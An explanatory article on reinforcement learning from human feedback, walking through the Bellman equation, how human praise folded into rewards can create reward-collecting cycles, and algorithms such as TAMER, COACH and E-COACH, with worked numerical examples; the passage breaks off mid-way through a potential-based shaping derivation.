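# Putting human feedback into the reward term of the Bellman equation, and why it is hard

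## Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error, using numerical scores of its behaviour. Usually a designer writes the rule that produces the scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), some or all of them come from people's judgements of what the agent does. This helps when success is easy to recognise but hard to define in a rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a robot that assists in a household and a car on busy city streets. The best-known use is in chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way.

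The Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the reward for a single step to the value of a situation, or state. A state's value is the reward for the next step plus the discounted (somewhat reduced) value of the state that follows. Human feedback that changes one reward can therefore change the value of every state from which the agent might reach that step.

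### States, rewards and returns

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for reaching state s' after action a in state s, a reward for each step and a discount factor. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the parts with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The room's physics determine the transitions, so the thermostat can influence the temperature but cannot change how the room responds to heating.

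The reward is the number attached to a single step. It is written r(s,a), or r(s,a,s') if it also depends on the state in which the step ends. Tying the reward to one step is restrictive. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that has to shear a sheep for wool. It can be hard to tell from one state or one step whether the agent has done so. MineDojo, a training environment for the game, instead computes the reward from the last several frames of video.

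A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions; for each state it gives the probability of each action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a course of behaviour:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even when a task has no end. Discounting also favours getting rewards sooner. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

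The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state when the agent follows a given policy. "Value" has no moral sense here. Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Its average over the policy's own choices is always zero.

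### The equation term by term

If V stands for the value under the best possible policy, the Bellman optimality equation is

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

where the sum runs over all next states s'. Inside the brackets, r(s,a) is the reward of the step the agent is about to take. The sum is the average value of the states where that step may land, each weighted by its probability, and γ shrinks this average because it lies one step in the future. The maximum picks the action for which the total is highest. The bracketed total is Q(s,a), so the best policy takes the action with the highest Q. To evaluate some fixed policy, good or bad, one replaces the maximum with an average over the actions which that policy takes.

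V appears on both sides of the equation, so value iteration finds it by repeated approximation. It starts with any guess for V, uses the right-hand side to compute a better one, and repeats. Murphy shows that each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, about 22 sweeps cut it to a tenth. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can estimate values from experience by moving V(s) a little towards r + γV(s') after each step.

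The choice of γ matters as much as the choice of reward. Murphy uses the example of a short row of cells with a reward of 1 for entering the goal. With γ = 0, only the step into the goal has any value, so the agent has no basis for choosing a move in cells further away. With γ = 1, a move towards the goal and a move away from it can both have a Q of 1, since the agent can still reach the goal later. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value.

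### A local change that acts at a distance

In a simple example, an agent can move through three states, s1, s2 and s3, to a goal where the task ends. Moving from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3 gives no reward, and moving from s3 to the goal gives a reward of 1. At s1 the agent can instead exit, which gives a reward of 1.5 and ends the task. In this example, γ is 0.9.

Calculated backwards, the value of s3 is 1, the value of s2 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the value of continuing from s1 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The exit gives a reward of 1.5, so the agent exits. The next calculation adds 1 to the reward of the last step and changes nothing else.

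| | Last step earns 1 | Last step earns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of s3 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of s2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Going on from s1 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Exit at s1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best choice at s1 | exit | go on |

The bonus changes the agent's choice at s1, even though no reward at s1 changed. A person who added the bonus because the last step looked well done may have had no opinion about the exit. The agent goes down the chain instead of exiting only if the bonus is above about 0.85.

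How much such a change affects the values of earlier states depends on γ, because a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ in the present state's value. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of about 0.53 would change the choice at s1, while with γ = 0.5 the bonus would have to exceed 5. The person giving feedback seldom sets γ or knows its value.

The change also takes three sweeps of value iteration to reach s1. If all values start at zero, the first sweep raises s3 to 2, the second raises s2 to 1.8, and the third raises s1 to 1.62. An agent that learns from experience may never discover the new reward, because if it always exits at s1, it never reaches the last step. This is one reason such agents sometimes try actions that look inferior.

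Extra rewards can also cause more obvious problems. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping is a form of bonus that leaves the best policies unchanged, but there is no particular reason to expect a person's spontaneous praise to take that form.

### Where human feedback can enter

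The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes advice applied to the reward function, the value function, the policy and the final decision. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work in which outside information assists an agent by changing the reward, the selection of actions or the agent's internal state. For the Bellman equation, it is useful to separate methods that change the reward term, methods that change the description of states, and methods that change the choice of action but not the reward.

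Human feedback in the reward term has the same effect as the bonus in the chain. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes adding a signal to an existing reward from replacing the reward altogether. If feedback is added, the existing reward already defines the task, and the feedback helps the agent with it. Feedback that replaces the reward defines the task itself, so there is no other number by which the agent's behaviour could be judged wrong.

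Feedback can also change the state representation, φ(s), the features by which a model describes a state. Suppose a dog sleeps in the corridor between s3 and the goal on half the days, and the agent can see it from s1. The last step earns 2 without the dog and 0 with it. If φ(s) records only the agent's position, the two kinds of day look the same, the last step earns 1 on average, and the agent always exits. If φ(s) also includes the dog, the agent goes on when the corridor is clear, which is worth 1.62, and exits when it is not. The agent's behavior changes because φ(s) now distinguishes the two cases, even though the payoffs are the same.

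The remaining option is to change the agent's choice of action directly. Suppose a person presses a button at s1 that makes the agent go on instead of exiting. The agent's estimates remain 0.81 for going on and 1.5 for exiting, so it exits again once the person leaves. Policy shaping is a less crude version, in which the agent infers from people's feedback which policy they have in mind and lets this influence its actions. Based on two earlier studies, *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports that policy shaping has generally performed better than adding feedback to the reward, because it leaves the reward function unchanged and so avoids convergence problems.

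### Evaluative feedback and comparisons

Most research uses two kinds of human judgement, evaluative feedback and comparisons. Evaluative feedback is praise or criticism of what the agent has just done, recorded as a number. A comparison is a judgement that one piece of behaviour is better than another. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a map from a piece of behaviour to a number, from 1 to 10 in its experiments, and a comparison as a verdict that one segment of behaviour is better than, worse than or equal to another. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts comparisons as evaluative too, since they also assess how well the agent did. Both kinds differ from corrective feedback, in which a person tells the agent what it should have done instead.

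A comparison contains less information than a pair of ratings, because ratings of 8 and 7 produce the same preference as ratings of 8 and 2. But comparisons do not depend on how each person uses the rating scale. Someone who rates everything two points lower than a colleague will still agree on which segment was better. Researchers also tend to assume that people find comparing easier than scoring. However, a comparison usually covers many steps and does not show which one decided it, so a statistical model has to estimate the reward of each step.

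Evaluative feedback is a number, but it is unclear whether it belongs in the reward term. Suppose a person watches the agent move from s1 to s2 in the original chain, where the last step earns 1, and scores the step by one of the quantities in the theory. The step's reward is 0 and its Q is 0.81. Its advantage, measured against the best policy, is 0.81 − 1.5 = −0.69, because the agent has passed up the exit. The score could therefore be neutral, positive or negative, depending on which quantity the person has in mind, and people do not say which. TAMER, by Knox and Stone, treats the human signal as a sample of the best policy's Q, while the later COACH treats it as a sample of the advantage.

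### How a language model fits the scheme

In the standard RLHF pipeline, as Lambert describes it, developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of its responses, and the developers train a reward model on these comparisons. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which calculates the probability that a person prefers one response to another from the difference between their scores. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to increase the reward model's score, minus a penalty (the KL penalty) for diverging from the fine-tuned model. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, the three stages used roughly 10,000 examples, 33,000 prompts with comparisons and 31,000 further prompts, respectively. RLHF is now one of several training stages, which also include reinforcement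 learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and code.

The reward model scores a whole response, but a language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. There are therefore two ways to treat text generation as a decision problem.

In the token-level framing, each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) defines the next state as the current state with the new token appended, so the transition is deterministic. In the simplest version, every token gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets the reward model's score. This is the same chain as before, now hundreds of steps long, and the final score has to propagate back to the choice of the first token.

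In the other framing, the whole response is one action. The prompt is the state, the model picks a response, the response receives a score, and the episode ends. This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit, in which the agent's choice affects its reward but not which situation comes next. The Bellman equation then loses its second term, the value of future states, so the value of a prompt is the highest score that any response to it can get.

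With one score at the end and γ = 1, every token's return is the final score, so the two framings have the same objective. RLHF practitioners set γ to 1, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes the result as a bandit problem even though it starts from single tokens. Lambert leaves out discounting because the score concerns the response as a whole. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 200-token answer would get credit for only about 14% of the score, and no principle would justify this.

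The choice of framing still affects how training assigns credit to tokens. Lambert gives an example with two responses that score 3 and 1. In the whole-response framing, the average is 2, so every token of the better response gets an advantage of +1 and every token of the worse one gets −1, even in any good sentences. In the token-level framing, a learned value function estimates V after each token, so the advantages can differ along the response, as with the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 in Lambert's example.

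Researchers disagree about whether the token-level view is useful. *One Framework to Rule Them All* reduces the problem to a bandit when transitions are deterministic, and calls it a common misconception to see RLHF as full reinforcement learning. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that the bandit view ignores how a language model produces text token by token, and defines rewards for single tokens. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) similarly objects that, apart from the KL penalty, the model gets no relevant feedback on intermediate tokens. The mathematical point seems right as long as people judge only complete responses. The token-level view helps when a value function or a reward gives information about parts of a response.

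An agent that calls tools, runs code and browses the web takes steps with separate consequences, and Lambert expects that discounting may become relevant again for such agents.

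## Adding praise and criticism directly to the reward

The most direct way to use evaluative feedback is to have a person watch the agent and press one button for praise and another for criticism. The program adds a number for each press to the reward of the step just taken, where it acts like the bonus in the three-state chain. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared this method with three other ways of combining a person's feedback with a task's own reward, and it did worst. Experiments on how people teach suggest that one reason is that most people use praise to comment on an action, and an agent that adds up such comments can often collect more reward by never finishing the task.

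### Predicting what the trainer will praise

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, which learns from a trainer's feedback alone and ignores any task reward. A model, Ĥ(s,a), learns to predict the number the trainer would give for action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

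At each time step, the program checks whether the trainer has pressed a button since the previous step. If so, it moves its prediction, Ĥ(s,a), part of the way towards the trainer's number, h. For example, if Ĥ(s,a) is 0.2, the trainer gives +1 and the model closes a tenth of the gap, the new prediction is 0.28. If the trainer has pressed nothing, the model stays the same, because the trainer may be distracted or already satisfied. The agent usually needs no random exploration, because criticism lowers the prediction for an action until another action has a higher prediction, and the agent then tries that action.

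People also take time to react, so if an agent acts several times a second, the action a trainer is judging is already past when the press comes. TAMER divides the credit for each press among recent steps, according to how likely the trainer was to be judging each one. One of the test tasks was mountain car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that reaction times are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

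TAMER does not add up future feedback, which amounts to setting γ to 0 in the Bellman equation. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before praising it, so the feedback resembles a Q-value more than a reward.

Agents trained this way learn quickly. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The best other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but they needed thousands of games and made no progress in the first 500. For the first five episodes of mountain car, agents trained by 19 people did better than two versions of SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that learns Q from the task reward. After that, one version caught up. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program.

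However, a TAMER agent can only be as good as its trainer's judgement, and an agent that learns from the task reward often outperforms it with enough practice. This is why researchers combine human feedback with the task reward.

### Four ways to combine praise with a task reward

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight combinations in mountain car. In each, a person first trained a TAMER agent, and SARSA(λ) then learned from the task reward with help from the finished Ĥ. Two combinations did particularly badly. One gave the learner Ĥ as an extra feature of the state and action, and the other gave it an extra action, "do what the TAMER agent would do". A version of potential-based shaping had almost no effect. Knox and Stone suggest that the trainers' feedback showed which action was better in a given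 state, but not which states were better, and a potential can only use information about states.

Four of the eight worked well, and the 2012 experiments examined them more closely. In the table, R is the task reward and β sets the strength of the human influence.

| Method | Rule | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) | The reward, and so every learned value |
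| Q augmentation | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) | The choice of action and the learning update |
| Action biasing | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a), only when choosing an action | The choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability β (at most 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise choose as usual | The choice of action |

In every method except Q augmentation, β shrinks after each episode so that the task reward ultimately determines the agent's behavior. The 2010 experiments multiplied β by 0.98 each time, halving it about every 34 episodes.

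Suppose that in some state of mountain car, Q is −40 for accelerating left and −41 for accelerating right, while Ĥ is −1 for left and +1 for right. With β = 1, action biasing compares −41 for left with −40 for right, and the car goes right. The trainer's feedback affects this choice but doesn't change Q, so if going right does take longer, its Q stays at about −41 and the car goes left again once β has shrunk.

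Reward shaping changes the estimate itself. Every step in mountain car has a task reward of −1, and Ĥ in these experiments was usually between −2 and 2. With β = 1, a step that the trainer liked very much would have a total reward of +1. As long as β stayed that high, the car could gain more reward by repeating such steps than by reaching the top.

Knox and Stone tested the four methods in mountain car and in cart pole, where a cart has to balance a pole and gets a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays upright. They counted a method as fully successful if it beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the TAMER agent alone, in total reward and in performance at the end of the run. Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully in both tasks. Q augmentation also succeeded fully in cart pole, but did significantly worse than those two. In mountain car, reward shaping and Q augmentation improved on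 SARSA(λ) but did not meet every criterion. In cart pole, reward shaping made no significant difference, even with the best β tested.

They also compared the methods across a range of β values, because a designer would not know the best one in advance. They looked at how each method did with its worst β, how wide the useful range was, and whether any one β worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. Methods did better when they affected the choice of action more directly and altered the learning update less.

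Their explanation is that reward shaping is meant to guide exploration but can do so only indirectly, by distorting the values the agent uses to choose actions. Action biasing guides exploration directly and leaves the agent to learn accurate values from experience. The evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and one author trained the cart-pole model. However, in the 2010 experiments, reward shaping was the only method that consistently improved final performance when the agent started with optimistic estimates of every action.

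A trainer may also want to step in while the agent is already learning from the task reward. For this case, Knox and Stone made β depend on the state, so that it rises in situations like those where the trainer has recently given feedback and fades when training stops. Action biasing and control sharing both did better than SARSA(λ) in both tasks, but each condition had only three training sessions, too few for statistical significance.

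### Rewards for going in circles

When praise is part of the reward, the agent adds it up over time. This can produce a positive cycle, which is a series of steps that returns the agent to where it started with a positive total reward. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a path to a house has five steps. The trainer gives +0.5 for each of the first four steps and +1 for the last, which ends the task. After the fourth step, the agent can instead go back to the start through a flower bed, which takes two steps at −0.5 each.

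The value of walking straight to the house is

0.5 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) + 0.95⁴ ≈ 1.85 + 0.81 ≈ 2.7

The value of one lap through the flower bed is

0.5 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) − 0.5 × (0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵) ≈ 1.85 − 0.79 ≈ 1.06

After six steps, the agent is back at the start and can repeat the circle. The value L of circling forever therefore satisfies L = 1.06 + 0.95⁶ × L, which gives L ≈ 4.0. This is more than 2.7, so an agent that maximises its return never enters the house.

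Each of the trainer's judgements was reasonable, since the steps along the path were right and the steps through the flower bed were wrong. To make the agent finish, the trainer would have to give a reward of more than about 2.6 for the last step, or a penalty of more than about 0.72 for each step through the flower bed. If γ were 1, no final reward would be large enough, because every lap would add another point. A potential-based shaping bonus cannot create such a cycle.

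Positive cycles help explain why adding praise to the learning update is risky. Action biasing avoids them because it uses Ĥ only to choose the current action and never sums it over time. But positive cycles cannot explain the whole ranking. In cart pole, the aim is to keep going, so the agent has no goal to avoid, yet reward shaping still came last. The indirect effect on exploration explains this result better. In mountain car, an agent could gain reward by not reaching the goal, yet reward shaping helped, perhaps because β shrank after every episode.

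### How people train a dog

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people produce positive cycles. The researchers had 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts in the lower left corner and has to follow the left and top edges to a house in the upper right, avoiding the garden on the other four tiles.

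On each of 24 trials, a different dog made a single move, and the participant responded on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The trials covered every possible move, so Ho and colleagues could add up each person's responses along any route.

The route of most interest was a six-step loop. The dog goes up twice and right once along the path, then down twice through the garden, then left to the start. If people reward correct moves and punish incorrect ones, four steps earn a reward and two a punishment. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, with an average of +1.20. With responses of +0.5 and −0.5, a final +1 for entering the house and γ = 0.95, going round the loop forever would be worth about 3.7, and going to the house about 2.3.

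The participants seem to have expected the dogs to care about future rewards, since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. They expected the dogs to value the feedback, but did not design it as a system of incentives.

Most of the 39 participants followed one of two patterns. Seventeen rewarded moves that brought the dog closer to the house by the correct route and punished other moves. Another 17 rewarded any step along the path, even away from the house, so a dog could earn endless praise by walking back and forth between two tiles. Most of this second group had mentioned the goal of reaching the house when asked to describe the task, so they had not simply misunderstood it. Only one participant gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximising learner.

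Judging single moves by different dogs is an artificial way to teach, so in a second experiment 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it improved over the first five days, behaved perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walked the loop on the eighth. This time 24 of the 37 people gave a positive total for the loop, and the average was +0.67. People gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved, but the rewards stayed positive.

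Ho, Cushman and colleagues extended this work in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). They computed the policy that would maximise reward under each of the original 39 people's feedback, and with γ = 0.99, 38 of the 39 policies contained a cycle. They also checked whether the mixture of treats and words on the scale had affected the results. At least one positive cycle was produced by 36 of the 40 people who could use only physical responses, such as shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and by 35 of the 40 who could only scold or praise.

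Another of their experiments gives some support to the opposite view. When the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop, the average total fell to +0.19, not significantly different from zero. Given enough time, people seem to stop giving too much praise for intermediate steps, at least on this loop. But an agent learning from the feedback as it arrives could discover the cycle long before then.

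### Guidance and encouragement

People also use a reward button for purposes other than judging the last action. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen and pick up, put down and use objects. The task had about 10,000 states. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates Q after each step using the reward and the value of the next state. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it, but the algorithm did not use this information.

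The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. For example, 15 of the 18 participants gave a reward for an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Leaving them there is not part of any correct way to bake the cake, so the reward only makes sense as a suggestion to pick one up. When eight of the participants rewarded a particular object, it was the one Sophie had last used less than half the time.

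Q-learning cannot represent a suggestion, because it credits the reward to the action Sophie has just completed. If she has just put down the spoon, the trainer might reward the bowl to get her to pick up the bowl next. Q then rises for putting down the spoon, and the Bellman update passes part of that increase to the steps before it.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Sophie's improvement doesn't fully explain this, since most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, or may have given up on criticism because it had no visible effect. A positive average is a problem for an agent that adds up rewards, because each additional step before the end of the task tends to increase the total.

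Participants also changed their behaviour as they got to know the learner. Many stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference. The participants gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, whereas Ho's participants gave smaller rewards as the dog improved. The first result concerns the frequency of rewards and the second their size, but in both cases the same action could receive different feedback at different times, which a reward function r(s,a) cannot express.

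### Discounting the future more heavily

One possible solution is to keep the praise in the reward and lower γ. In the example of the path and the flower bed, the agent stops circling when γ is below about 0.90. At exactly 0.9, going to the house is worth 2.38 and circling is worth 2.34. At 0.75, the values are 1.68 and 1.33.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that earlier researchers had generally discounted human reward heavily without remarking on it. When a programmer writes the reward function, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9. In systems that learned from human reward, it was usually between 0.7 and 0.9, and in TAMER it was 0. One project used 0.99, but its agent took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone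 concluded from experiments that heavy discounting is necessary when a task ends at a goal.

The disadvantage is that the agent can hardly plan. With γ = 0.75, a reward ten steps away counts for less than 6% of its full value, so the trainer has to comment on nearly every step. The trainer cannot just show the agent where the goal is and leave it to find the way.

Knox and Stone therefore tried changing the task so that the agent returns to the start after reaching the goal and keeps collecting rewards. In the example, suppose the agent is back at the start immediately after entering the house. With γ = 0.95, going to the house repeatedly is worth 2.67 / (1 − 0.95⁵), or about 11.8, compared with 4.0 for circling. In several user studies, agents in such continuing tasks learned successfully with little discounting, and Knox and Stone describe their algorithm as the first to do so with human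 reward.

However, that algorithm updated the value of every state in each sweep, which is impractical in a large task. When the agent mostly updated states close to its current position, the positive bias in people's feedback caused problems again, even though the task never ended.

### Praise as a verdict on an action

Another solution is for the learner to take praise to mean the action was correct and punishment to mean it was incorrect, rather than treating praise as reward to accumulate. Ho and colleagues describe such a learner. In their 2019 version, it starts with a set of policies the teacher might have in mind and uses each response to update the probability of each policy. This learner gains nothing by walking the loop, because being told twice that a step is right is no better than being told once. TAMER behaves similarly when it picks the action with the highest Ĥ.

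This reading fits the 17 people who rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but not the 17 who rewarded every step along the path. If a teacher praises the dog equally for walking towards the house and away from it, a learner that treats praise as a judgment of each move cannot tell which way to go. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to reach the house.

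In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) consider a trainer who gives 1 when the agent does what the trainer would have done and 0 otherwise. They argue that these numbers can safely serve as rewards. An agent that always agrees with the trainer gets 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each disagreement removes a term from the sum, so the best policy is the trainer's own.

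The argument assumes that the task never ends. Suppose instead that the correct route finishes the task in four steps. With γ = 0.95, the agent gets 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ ≈ 3.7 for following it. If the agent steps forward and back forever, it gets rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, worth 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3. So a verdict that can safely guide the choice of action can still create a positive cycle when it is used as a reward in a task that ends.

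### Praise as an advantage

People's feedback on the same action can change, which neither a fixed reward nor a fixed verdict allows for. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that even the sign of the feedback can change. Participants had to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain tiles. In the first two episodes, some participants saw a bad dog that crossed those tiles, others saw an "alright" dog that took a permitted detour, and the rest saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

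The participants rated the dog's first step on a scale from −50 to 50. People who had seen the bad dog gave an average of +9.8, those who had seen the alright dog gave −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave −10.8. So the same step in the same place received praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before.

An advantage also changes with the learner's behavior. Suppose that crossing the forbidden tiles has a Q of 0, the detour 0.6 and the shortest route 1. The detour has an advantage of about +0.6 for a dog that nearly always crosses the forbidden tiles, because V is about 0, but about −0.4 for a dog that nearly always takes the shortest route, because V is about 1. The advantage of any action approaches zero as the agent comes to choose it every time, which also explains why people give smaller rewards as a learner improves.

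However, the advantage does not match people's feedback exactly. If a dog always takes the detour, the detour's advantage is zero, yet people who had seen this dog gave clearly negative feedback. They may have been comparing the detour with the shortest route as well as with the dog's earlier behaviour, or losing patience because the dog had not improved.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback of this kind. It belongs to a family of methods that adjust the policy directly. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy π, α for the learning rate and f for the trainer's feedback, the update is

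Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s,a) makes action a more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the other way. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for the agent choosing some actions more often than others.

The usual version of this method uses an estimate of the advantage in place of f. The agent learns a value function V and calculates r + γV(s') − V(s), which measures how much better the step turned out than expected. COACH replaces this calculation with the person's number. It needs neither a reward nor a value function, because the trainer in effect supplies the estimate that the agent would otherwise compute using the Bellman equation.

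If f equals the advantage on average, or differs from Q by an amount that depends only on the state, the policy converges to a local optimum. To give such feedback, the trainer has to know how the agent currently behaves. People can only infer this by watching, but they may be fairly good at it. In the 2015 experiment by Ho and colleagues, participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its true ability at 0.93 on average. The task used a grid of nine tiles, however, and a complex agent may be much harder to judge.

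MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and one of the researchers trained it with a game controller that sent +1, +4 or −1. To allow for reaction time, the program applied each signal to what the robot had done six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. A +1 or −1 mostly affected the last second or so of behaviour, while a +4 affected almost everything the robot had done in the past few minutes.

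The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple, such as following a ball. The other two built on earlier lessons. In one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave +4 when it arrived. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the others.

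TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned, because it uses each number the trainer gives as a target for its prediction. Suppose that many quick presses have raised Ĥ for staying still to 4, and the trainer later gives a single +1 for the same action. The error is −3, so the praise lowers the prediction and can lead the robot to choose another action. On the TurtleBot, the trainer rewarded the robot once for correctly staying still, and it started to drive forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive number makes the action more likely.

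This comparison was a demonstration with an expert trainer who knew both algorithms, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary users would do. The algorithm needs some adjustment for each setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) combines COACH with deep learning and assumes a delay of one step, just over a second, because this suited its task and trainers better. It also restricts the feedback to −1, 0 and 1, which indicates the direction of a change but not the size of the advantage. The convergence argument does not strictly cover such feedback.

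### When the agent does not know which kind of feedback it is getting

Trainers do not say which kind of feedback they are giving, so Shah and colleagues examined how several algorithms behave when the feedback is a reward for the step, a verdict or an advantage. They found that COACH wrongly gives early and late steps in an episode the same weight, as if γ were 1. In their example, the agent can go left for rewards of 4 and then 10, or right for an immediate 10. Going left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH prefers it for any γ.

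Their own version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. It also keeps a record of all earlier actions in the episode, so that a later reward can strengthen the actions that led to it. When the feedback is an advantage, which already includes the future, this record does not cause double counting on average. Later advantages average zero under the agent's current policy, so only the advantage of the action itself remains.

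| Feedback | TAMER | Q-learning | COACH | E-COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step | Poor, because it ignores later rewards | Finds the best policy | Can go wrong when γ is below 1 | Converges |
| Verdict (1 or 0) | Chooses the right actions | Copies the trainer's policy if the steps never end | Can go wrong when γ is below 1 | Converges if the steps never end |
| Advantage | Mixed results | Worked in a simple test, but without a proof | Converges | Converges |

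In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER failed with rewards and had difficulty with advantages. The feedback in this test followed the definitions exactly, and the proofs also assume a consistent trainer. Real trainers may praise one step because it was correct, praise the next because it was an improvement, and then reward an empty bowl to suggest what to do next. "Converges" means that the policy settles at a local optimum or a saddle point, which may not be the best policy overall.

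## Which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged

Adding praise to a reward can make going in circles worth more to an agent than finishing its task, but some additions can never change which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified these additions in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their work followed a well-known failure, which Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm had trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

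### Potential-based shaping

Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Potential-based shaping adds the following term to the reward of each step:

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The theorem states that adding this term leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever Φ and the transition probabilities are. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace this half of the theorem to work by Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues proved a partial converse. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also leaves the best policies unchanged.

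To see why the theorem holds, call the states the agent visits x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

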